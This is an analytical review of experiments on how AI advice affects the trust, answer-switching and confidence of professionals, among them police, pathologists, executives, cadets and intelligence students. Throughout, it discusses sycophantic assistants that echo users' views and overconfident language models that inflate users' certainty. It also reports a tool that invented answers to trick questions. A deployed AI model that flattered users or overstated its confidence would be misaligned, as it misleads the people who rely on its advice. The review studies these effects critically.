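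## Police officers and executives: advice to people with professional judgment

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task. Professionals do, and their experience may help them spot bad advice, but it also gives them firmer views for an AI to confirm.

Research on professionals covers two effects that are easy to confuse. Professionals may accept AI advice more readily when it agrees with them, and AI advice may make people more confident. Either can happen without the other. A police officer who ignores every recommendation that contradicts their view may be no surer of that view than before. A manager may change a forecast because of AI advice and be more confident in the new one.

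Many of these studies used decision-support systems, software that gives information or recommendations to the person making a decision. These systems usually make the same recommendation whatever the user thinks, so they can confirm a user's view by coincidence but aren't sycophantic.

### Dutch police officers and escape routes

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether police officers trust advice more when it fits their professional intuition. In an online survey, 124 Dutch officers read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offenders had fled, and the officer had to go to one of two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended a location. The officers could not discuss the recommendation with the system.

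The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand, who said that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by highway in fast cars. A recommendation to wait near the highway therefore matched professional intuition, while a recommendation to wait at the other location contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched and whether it came with a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee via the highway. This gave four groups, and the officers completed 294 scenarios in total. The table shows their average trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

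| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice about 0.38 points more than contradictory advice, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant, but officers still rated contradictory advice above the scale's midpoint of 4 on average. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

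The true effect may also be smaller. Without explanations, officers who received matching advice also reported almost 0.6 points more trust in technology generally than those who received contradictory advice. With explanations, the two groups' general trust was about equal, and officers trusted matching advice only 0.27 points more than contradictory advice. The researchers suggest that matching advice may have raised general trust in technology.

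The evidence that officers followed matching advice more often is weaker. Selten and colleagues report that each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, but not how often officers followed matching and contradictory advice. If the match affected behaviour only through trust, their figures imply that it raised the share who followed the advice from about 57% to 59%. The real difference could be larger, since an officer might head for the highway simply because it was the obvious place to go. A group of officers who chose a location without any recommendation could have shown where officers would have gone anyway, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

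Explanations had no significant effect on trust. The estimated gain was 0.13 points, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.40, so the effect could still be as large as that of matching advice. But the result suggests that one sentence of reasoning won't reliably persuade a professional whose intuition disagrees with the advice.

The experiment is evidence that agreement makes advice more acceptable. But the researchers did not ask officers how confident they were in their choice, so the experiment can't show whether agreement also makes professionals more confident.

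### Why trusting agreement can be reasonable

Selten and colleagues interpret their result as confirmation bias, but a sensible person would also trust advice more when it matches what they know. Suppose an analyst judges whether each of 100 military exercises is cover for an attack and gets 70 right. A system judges the same exercises independently and gets 80 right.

| | Number of exercises | System is right | Analyst is right |
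|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 62 | 56 (90%) | 56 (90%) |
| They disagree | 38 | 24 (63%) | 14 (37%) |

The system is right in 90% of the cases where it agrees with the analyst and in 63% of the 38 cases where it disagrees, so the analyst has good reason to trust it more when it agrees. But rejecting its advice whenever it disagrees would be a mistake, because it is right more often than the analyst in those cases. The police scenarios had no correct location, so they can't show whether officers made this mistake.

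Agreement is informative here only because the system reached its answer independently. As in the autumn exercise, agreement from an assistant that would have endorsed either answer is not evidence. Professionals who have learned to treat agreement from independent systems as a good sign might do the same with a chatbot that has read their opinion, though none of these studies tested this.

### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's contract

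*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for two biases. The first was automation bias, also a concern with military users, which means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The second was selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

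Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and others were told that they came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the scores or the evaluations.

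Few people followed the score, and they were about as likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm as when it came from consultants. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dropped her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. This difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had preregistered. It came mainly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The gap could be smaller with the algorithm by chance, but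 the experiment gives little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed 1,345 civil servants from a panel that covered defence and the police as well as ministries and local government. Civil servants of Dutch descent dropped the lowest-scoring teacher less often when she had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%), the reverse of the earlier pattern. Civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%).

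The researchers attribute the absence of selective adherence to a scandal then in the news. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefits fraud, and officials had wrongly accused many families, often of Moroccan or Turkish origin. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, weeks before the survey. About a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms.

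The responses of the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms give this explanation some support. Among them, the algorithm was not significantly less influential than the consultants (6.9% against 8.8%), but a difference would also be harder to detect in this smaller group. The researchers had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal, so they can't show that the scandal changed anyone's behaviour. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the changed surname and taken care not to appear prejudiced.

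If the explanation is right, professionals can learn to treat AI advice more critically. A scandal that brings down a government is a much stronger lesson than the warning labels that failed to reduce a chatbot's influence in the experiments described earlier.

These results are compatible with the police experiment because they concern a different kind of match. A score can match a stereotype about Moroccan teachers without matching the participant's own opinion of the teacher, and nobody recorded that opinion before showing the score. In all three experiments, most people preferred the written evaluation to a score that conflicted with it, which is consistent with the idea that people weigh a machine's advice against what else they know.

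### Psychologists who had already made a diagnosis

In the police experiment, the researchers used interviews to decide what officers would find intuitive, but an individual officer may have disagreed. Comparing advice with a judgment the same person has already made avoids this problem.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students using a mock AI system that assessed patients and recommended how urgently to treat them. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants read a case and made a preliminary diagnosis before they saw the recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

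People who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their judgment. Experience may therefore strengthen the preference for agreement. This scepticism could be sensible, because real experts have better grounds for doubting such recommendations. But the psychologists rated their own expertise, and people who overrate themselves would be just as sceptical with less justification.

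### Pathologists and false confirmation

Agreement is most harmful when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Researchers call this false confirmation, and Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied it in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the same images, this time seeing a real AI model's predictions. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made realistic errors on the rest.

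The researchers focused on cases in which both of the expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points. They estimated how much each final answer depended on the AI's prediction and how much on the expert's first estimate.

| AI's prediction | Weight on the AI | Weight on own first estimate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the expert's estimate and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
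| More than 15 points from the expert's estimate | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

A weight of 0.60 means that raising the AI's prediction by 10 points would have raised the expert's final answer by about 6 points. The experts seem to have relied on the AI more when it shared their mistake, and they were more confident in those answers.

This experiment is unusual in covering both effects in professionals, but the evidence for each is limited. When the expert's first estimate is close to the AI's prediction, it is hard to tell statistically which one the expert followed. On a simpler measure, experts moved an average of 55% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's prediction when the two were close, and 49% when the two were far apart.

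Rosbach and colleagues compared confidence across different images and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. An expert and an AI may tend to agree about images that look clear, and the expert might have been just as confident about those images without the AI. To show that agreement raised confidence, the researchers would need to compare each expert's confidence in the same image before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

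Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second timer, which is relevant to military staffs that work against deadlines. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI overall, but their use of its advice appeared to depend less on how close it was to their first estimate. The researchers suggest that hurried experts may follow a system whether or not it agrees with them. If so, time pressure would replace confirmation bias with automation bias.

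Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study. The doctors had made these diagnoses before the AI confirmed them, so it did not cause all of the errors, but it could have given the doctors less reason to reconsider.

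A system can cause such errors and still be worth using. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of AI advice in pathology, found that AI generally improved performance. It also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, which time pressure did not increase. A hospital or headquarters would have to weigh the mistakes a system confirms against those it corrects.

### Executives and the price of Nvidia shares

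A widely reported experiment with business leaders seems more relevant to the concern about agreeable chatbots, because it used ChatGPT and its participants became more confident. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

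*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent price and privately forecast what it would be in one month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT alone or to talk to one another in small groups without AI. Afterwards, everyone made a new forecast.

People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer group became less likely to do so. Çelebi reports the direction of the changes in accuracy and confidence but not their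 size.

The results give little reason to think that ChatGPT told the executives what they wanted to hear. A sycophantic adviser would have encouraged both those who expected a rise and those who expected a fall, pushing their forecasts apart or leaving them where they were. Instead, the researchers report that the average forecast rose. This looks more like the effect of the alarmist AI in the earlier table, which moved everyone in the same direction whatever they had believed.

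Sycophancy could still have contributed if most executives were already optimistic about Nvidia, whose share price had risen sharply. To test this, the researchers could have compared executives who began with high and low forecasts, or randomly varied whether executives told ChatGPT their forecasts.

ChatGPT's own optimism could explain the rise, even if it wasn't agreeing with its users. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models give too much weight to a share's recent performance and forecast returns too optimistically. Such a model would predict a further rise for Nvidia even without any sign of the user's opinion. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, careful instructions reduced these biases only modestly, even though the models could explain them.

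The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the executive's forecast from ChatGPT would prevent it from agreeing with the forecast but would not make it less optimistic. Similarly, an intelligence team could stop an assistant from echoing its views and still receive estimates that assume an adversary will keep behaving as it has recently.

The accuracy result depends on a single share price. For example, suppose the average forecast starts at $150, and ChatGPT raises it to $155 while peers lower it to $148. If the price ends at $140, the ChatGPT group has become less accurate and the peer group more accurate, but if it ends at $160, the reverse is true. Because the experiment covered only one share and one month, its 300 forecasts provide only one test of whether optimism was a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT made these executives more optimistic than that it makes executives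 worse forecasters in general.

The evidence on confidence is indirect too. A forecast of $152.37 looks more certain than one of $150, but the executive may have copied the figure from ChatGPT. Nobody asked the executives how likely their forecasts were to be within, say, $10 of the real price, so their calibration is unknown.

Discussion with peers also differed from ChatGPT's advice in several ways at once. A group of executives brings several opinions and perhaps recent news, while the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. The researchers suggest that people in a group avoid extreme forecasts for fear of looking naive, and that ChatGPT's detailed answers impressed executives enough that they trusted it over their own judgment. The experiment had no group that made a second forecast after thinking alone. The comparison is still relevant to staff who are considering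 replacing discussion among colleagues with AI, but it can't show which feature of the discussion they would lose.

### More accurate and more overconfident

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured confidence directly and included a group without AI. Participants answered ten yes-or-no questions that required reasoning about facts, and stated the probability that each answer was right. The payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities. The participants were online recruits, not professionals, so the experiment shows how AI advice can affect confidence but not whether expertise changes the effect.

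Participants could then revise their answers. One group received no help, another saw a language model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence in it. The analysis included 1,161 people. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
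| AI's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| AI's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The AI's answers improved accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points compared with the group that had no help. But confidence rose more than accuracy, so overconfidence also grew, by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann had also found higher accuracy and higher certainty in their economic tasks, but did not report whether certainty rose more than accuracy.

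Sun and colleagues conclude that AI input more than doubled overconfidence. The increase in points is a better guide than the multiple, because the starting level was low and depended on whom they counted. They excluded about 200 people who often reported confidence below 50%. Such ratings make little sense on a yes-or-no question, because a person who thinks an answer is probably wrong can give the other one. With those people included, overconfidence started at only one or two points.

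The models' own overconfidence contributed to the result. On the questions used, GPT-4o gave an average confidence of 94% and was right 68% of the time. These models date from 2024, and a better-calibrated model might do less harm. People also failed to discount the model's weaker answers. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answer did not make people more accurate but still raised their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points.

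The effect came from people with below-average initial confidence, whose accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points and whose overconfidence rose by 7 to 14 points. The others hardly changed on either measure. Such advice might likewise do little harm or good to an experienced analyst who starts out confident, though confidence about general-knowledge questions is a poor proxy for professional expertise.

The models answered the questions without any information about the participants' views, so they agreed with some people and contradicted others. The researchers did not report how much of the added confidence came from agreement and how much from contradiction. Their experiment shows that an AI can make people overconfident even when its answers are not tailored to their views. The studies of police officers and psychologists show that professionals prefer advice that agrees with them, but this is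 a separate finding, and neither establishes the other.

### How the two effects could combine

The 100 military exercises show what could happen if both effects occurred in the same person. Suppose the analyst accepts the system's advice when it agrees with them and keeps their own answer when it doesn't. The system can then change the analyst's confidence but never their answers. The analyst gets 70 exercises right, the same as without the system, even though following it every time would have gotten them 80.

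In the 62 cases where the analyst agrees with the independent, more accurate system, they can reasonably go from 70% confident to 90%. In the 38 disagreements, the analyst has only a 37% chance of being right, so they should change their answer. If they instead dismiss the system and stay 70% confident, their average confidence over all 100 exercises is 83%, but they are still right only 70% of the time.

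A sycophantic assistant would make this worse. If it agreed with the analyst on all 100 exercises and the analyst treated each agreement as an independent opinion, the analyst would be 90% confident every time and still right only 70% of the time. No one would see a disagreement that could alert them to the problem.

This calculation is an illustration, and no study has tested whether intelligence analysts behave this way. A team could check its own habits by having analysts record their answer and confidence level before and after consulting the system. If contradictory advice almost never changed an answer or lowered anyone's confidence, the team would know it was using the system mainly for reassurance.

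## West Point cadets and other military users given AI advice

An experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, recorded people's answers before and after they received advice but not their confidence, so it can show how often advice changed an answer but not how sure people became when the advice agreed with them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, wanted to know whether future officers rely on AI more than civilians do. They had reasons to expect either answer, since the speed of combat could push officers to defer to machines, but West Point also teaches its cadets about AI and its limits.

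### The aircraft task

In May 2025, 236 cadets from a required international relations course took part for a little course credit. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten more aircraft with only 7 or 10 seconds to look. They could see only part of each aircraft, and the last five rounds were harder than the first five.

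After giving an initial answer, the cadet usually received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Because they also randomized whether the advice was right, it matched a cadet's first answer only by chance. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

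Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in an earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had run that survey in 2022, giving the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

### How often people changed their answers

The table shows the average switching rates, meaning how often people changed their answer after receiving advice.

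| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Advice from an AI | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Advice from a human analyst | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Well-tested adviser | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Adviser still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |

Kahn and colleagues don't state which rounds they used as the denominator for these rates, so the ratios between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but testing made almost no difference to the public.

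The cadets' response was sensible, since the amount of testing was all they knew about an adviser's reliability. But it couldn't improve their answers in this experiment, because well-tested and poorly tested advisers were equally likely to be right.

Skill at the task may explain part of this difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly on average, while the comparison group identified 52%, barely better than chance. In the full survey of 9,000 people, those with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 20% of the time when a well-tested AI advised them and 16% when the AI was still in testing. People who did badly in practice made no such distinction. The cadets may therefore have paid attention to testing partly because they were good at identifying aircraft, regardless of what West Point had taught them about AI.

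Horowitz and Kahn also found that people relied on AI more as their background in it increased, up to a point, and then relied on it less. They measured background from knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for people with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this. The cadets had more background in AI than the comparison group, so on this pattern they would be less likely to over-rely on it.

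### Wrong advice and correct advice

Changing an answer can introduce a mistake or correct one. To separate the two, Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. They counted following incorrect advice as automation bias and any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion.

By this count, automation bias occurred in 3.9% of the cadets' rounds and 9.0% of the public's. The study's strongest result comes from a separate analysis that covered only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (margin of error 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The two ranges don't overlap.

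The aversion rates were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals don't fit that description. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine of these, or 524, should have included AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of those 524 rounds, or 262, but the reported total is 516.

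The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44.4% would then not measure distrust, and the study could not establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI.

The same problem would make the automation bias figures too low, since nobody can switch to an answer they have already given. But it probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. If the cadets' first answers were right more often, as they were in the practice rounds, the cadets had more chances to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, yet they did so less often.

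### Good judgment or attachment to a first answer

A cadet who is right 77% of the time working alone should switch to an independent source's conflicting answer only if the source is right more than 77% of the time. Someone who is right 52% of the time should switch to the answer of almost any competent adviser. Good calibration would therefore make the cadets switch less often than the public, even if both groups had the same attitude to AI.

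Stubbornness would have the same effect. A cadet who never changed an answer would never follow wrong advice, and so would appear free of automation bias, but would also never correct a mistake. The best way to tell the two apart would be to count how often cadets accepted the AI's answer in rounds where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The published counts don't isolate these rounds. The cadets did respond more to well-tested advisers, which is some evidence against pure stubbornness.

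The role of training is also uncertain. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. But all the cadets attended West Point, so the researchers could not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The result could also reflect how West Point selects its students, or the fact that they expect to use such systems in combat. In the adjusted analysis, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so this analysis does not support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was the cause.

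Attitudes toward AI may have contributed. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but had a lower opinion of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

### What the experiment can't show about agreement

The researchers did not ask cadets to rate their confidence or their trust in the advice. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether agreement makes military users overconfident, or whether cadets trust matching advice more, as Dutch police officers did. If a cadet went from 60% to 90% sure that an aircraft was an enemy after the AI agreed, the experiment would record only that the cadet kept the same answer. It would record the same thing if the cadet's confidence had stayed at 60%. The researchers could have tested both questions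 with the same task just by adding the ratings, since the AI should have agreed with the first answer in about half the rounds that included AI advice.

The advice was also much simpler than a chatbot's, consisting of a verdict, "friendly" or "enemy", and a sentence about the adviser's testing. The cadets could not converse with the adviser, although Defense One describes it as a chatbot. It offered no praise or selected evidence, so it could not have the effect that one-sided facts had in the political experiments. Cadets could also check the verdict against the shape of a tail, while an officer judging a government's intentions has nothing comparable to check against.

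Cadets are not serving officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The two groups also did the task three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a good reason to think the task was equally difficult in both years, but people's willingness to trust AI could have changed in between.

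### Strike decisions and video labels

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a larger study, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It ran two experiments using a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to select targets. The abstract, quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026).

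The Israeli personnel preferred human sources to AI, but this is a different kind of aversion from the one Kahn and colleagues counted. It doesn't show that they rejected good advice, since refusing to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may have been the right decision. The West Point cadets showed no clear preference for human advisers, perhaps because nobody would die if they misjudged a picture.

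The gap between AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. By contrast, a one-sentence explanation had no significant effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. If detail makes military users more willing to accept a recommendation, a list of supporting facts from an agreeable assistant might have the same effect, though this is an inference. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions participants giving their own view of a strike before they saw the recommendation. The reported results cover the source of the advice and how detailed it was, but not whether it agreed with the user.

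In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that simulated AI advice, whether correct or incorrect, did not significantly change how often 81 Australian trainee officers made the right decision about whether to shoot. The trainees watched short videos of an unknown person near friendly troops. The person carried a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. In some videos, the advice appeared as labels that identified objects, imitating image-recognition software.

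The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the person themselves. The margins of error were also wide enough to hide a moderate effect. The experiment did not test advice that confirms a prior view, because the labels were on screen while the trainees were still deciding.

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers received no advice from AI, but answered questions about hypothetical AI systems with different features. They put more trust in systems that had non-lethal purposes, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured attitudes to AI in general, so it can't show how an officer would react to an assistant that agreed or disagreed with them.

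### Language models in staff exercises

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two US Army training exercises from July 2025. These came closer to the work of a military staff because participants used a language model while developing plans and policies. They used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network.

In one exercise, a team planning for the US Army's Pacific command asked Donovan for solutions early on. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, but one member still deferred to the plan and said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay to automation bias and to anchoring, the influence of a first suggestion on later judgment.

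The plan came from the machine, so this was deference to AI advice rather than AI confirming what the team already thought. But the remark illustrates how someone could use a machine's approval to defend a plan after colleagues have found a fault in it. Someone could make the same argument if an assistant readily approved the team's own plans.

In the other exercise, army strategists in training wrote proposals for how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack. At the end, the lead facilitator pointed out that the proposals had failed to address Taiwan, which Donovan hadn't raised either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't suggest considerations missing from both their instructions and the users' papers. One episode is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as they don't report asking Donovan what the students had left out.

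Donovan affected the students much as an agreeable assistant would, because nothing in its replies challenged their omission. But it did not simply echo them, since its first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy they eventually proposed. Neither exercise compared an assistant that supported the team's view with one that challenged it, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

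### An AI tool for intelligence students

The experiment closest to an intelligence analyst's work involved 29 German soldiers, all students on a master's programme in intelligence. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave them 50 news articles and 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Governments had given conflicting accounts of the attack. Fourteen soldiers used a language-model tool that answered questions with references, summarized articles and labelled names and places. The other 15 used the same interface with keyword search and no AI.

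Seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average, provided the reference answers. The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on the factual part of the task, compared with 11.5 for those without. Both groups also estimated how likely various statements were on a five-point scale. The estimates of soldiers with AI differed from the analysts' by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.04 for those without. The tool helped most with questions that had short, factual answers. It made no detectable difference on questions that needed a longer argument, which are probably closer to the question of whether an exercise is cover for an attack.

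The soldiers also rated their confidence in their judgments as low, moderate or high. The AI and non-AI groups' ratings were about equally far from the experts'. Nitzl and colleagues report that soldiers who used the AI tool were no more confident, although they gave better answers. In the online experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues, by contrast, AI advice raised confidence more than accuracy. The German soldiers may have felt they hadn't had time to read enough, whichever tool they used. But with 29 people and a three-point scale, the experiment could easily have missed a change in confidence. The scale also followed NATO guidance, which defines "confidence" more narrowly and ties it to the quality of the sources.

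Nitzl and colleagues did not test how advice that confirmed soldiers' existing views affected them. They didn't record those views beforehand, and they had no version of the tool that favoured them. However, the tool showed a related weakness when it gave wrong answers to two trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, when there were none. The researchers explain that the language model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

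The false assumptions came from the researchers' questions rather than the soldiers' beliefs, but analysts often build their existing beliefs into their questions. If the officer asked such a tool which signs show that the autumn exercise is cover for an attack, it might list some even if the files contained no good evidence of an attack.

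## Intelligence analysts before AI: experiments and the Iraq weapons estimate

Judging what agreeable AI could add to confirmation bias and groupthink requires knowing how common both already are among analysts who work without it. The evidence consists of a few small experiments and the inquiries into the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons, which was badly wrong.

### Army analysts and an enemy attack

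*Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) reported an experiment in which US Army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), the analysts worked in pairs, and each pair read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

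The pairs then received three rounds of 15 intelligence reports and updated their answer and confidence after each round. In every round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, they rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted the route they favoured.

The pairs started with different views of where the attack would come, but their confidence was generally high and tended to rise whichever route they chose. They usually recognized when a report contradicted their view, but gave it less weight than supporting reports. They often rated contradictory reports as neutral and sometimes took them for deliberate deception.

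A small difference in weight can have a large effect when there are many reports. Suppose a pair starts at even odds between two routes and receives nine equally strong reports for each. If each report should double the odds of the route it supports, the two sets cancel out and the pair should stay at 50%. If the pair gives full weight to reports for the route it favours, but divides the odds by only 1.5 for each contrary report, it ends at about 13 to 1, or 93%.

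However, the rise in confidence is weaker evidence of bias than the uneven weights. The third route received no support, so its probability should have fallen and the probabilities of the other two should have risen. A pair that began at 60%, 30% and 10% could reasonably have ended near 67% for its favourite. Pairs that favoured different routes could therefore all have gained some confidence without any bias.

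Analysts are sometimes right to suspect deception, since enemies do plant false evidence. Suspicion becomes a bias when analysts apply it only to reports that contradict their views.

Later experiments by Tolcott and colleagues suggest that the bias depends on working conditions. According to Tolcott in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992), a brief orientation on errors of judgment reduced it, as did displays showing how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts who could choose what to ask about also paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who passively received reports. Experience did not clearly protect analysts from the bias. Fallesen notes in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (1993) that the more experienced analysts in the 1989 experiment tended to predict events that would confirm their expectations.

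### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes and colleagues, who included Lehner, tested whether the result would hold in a longer analysis with different participants. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. Participants were asked to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The US Navy had considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark of static electricity, or a gun captain had planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could find real evidence for all three.

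Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed. They also rated how far each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation, on a scale from −2 to +2. Half rated the evidence as they read it, filling in a grid with the evidence in rows and the explanations in columns. The other half rated it only after the last round. The grid is the core of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique meant to reduce confirmation bias.

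The researchers chose evidence that at first favoured ramming and the planted device, then brought in evidence against both. By their own count, the evidence as a whole best supported static electricity. But participants still gave ramming the most points on average at the end, with 36 among those who used the grid as they read and 43 among the rest. Cheikes and colleagues call this only weak evidence that people stuck to their first impressions, because many participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence was.

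They mainly tested whether people who found an explanation likely after one round gave higher ratings to the evidence for it in the next. The correlation was 0.31 overall, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The table shows how it varied with experience and use of the grid.
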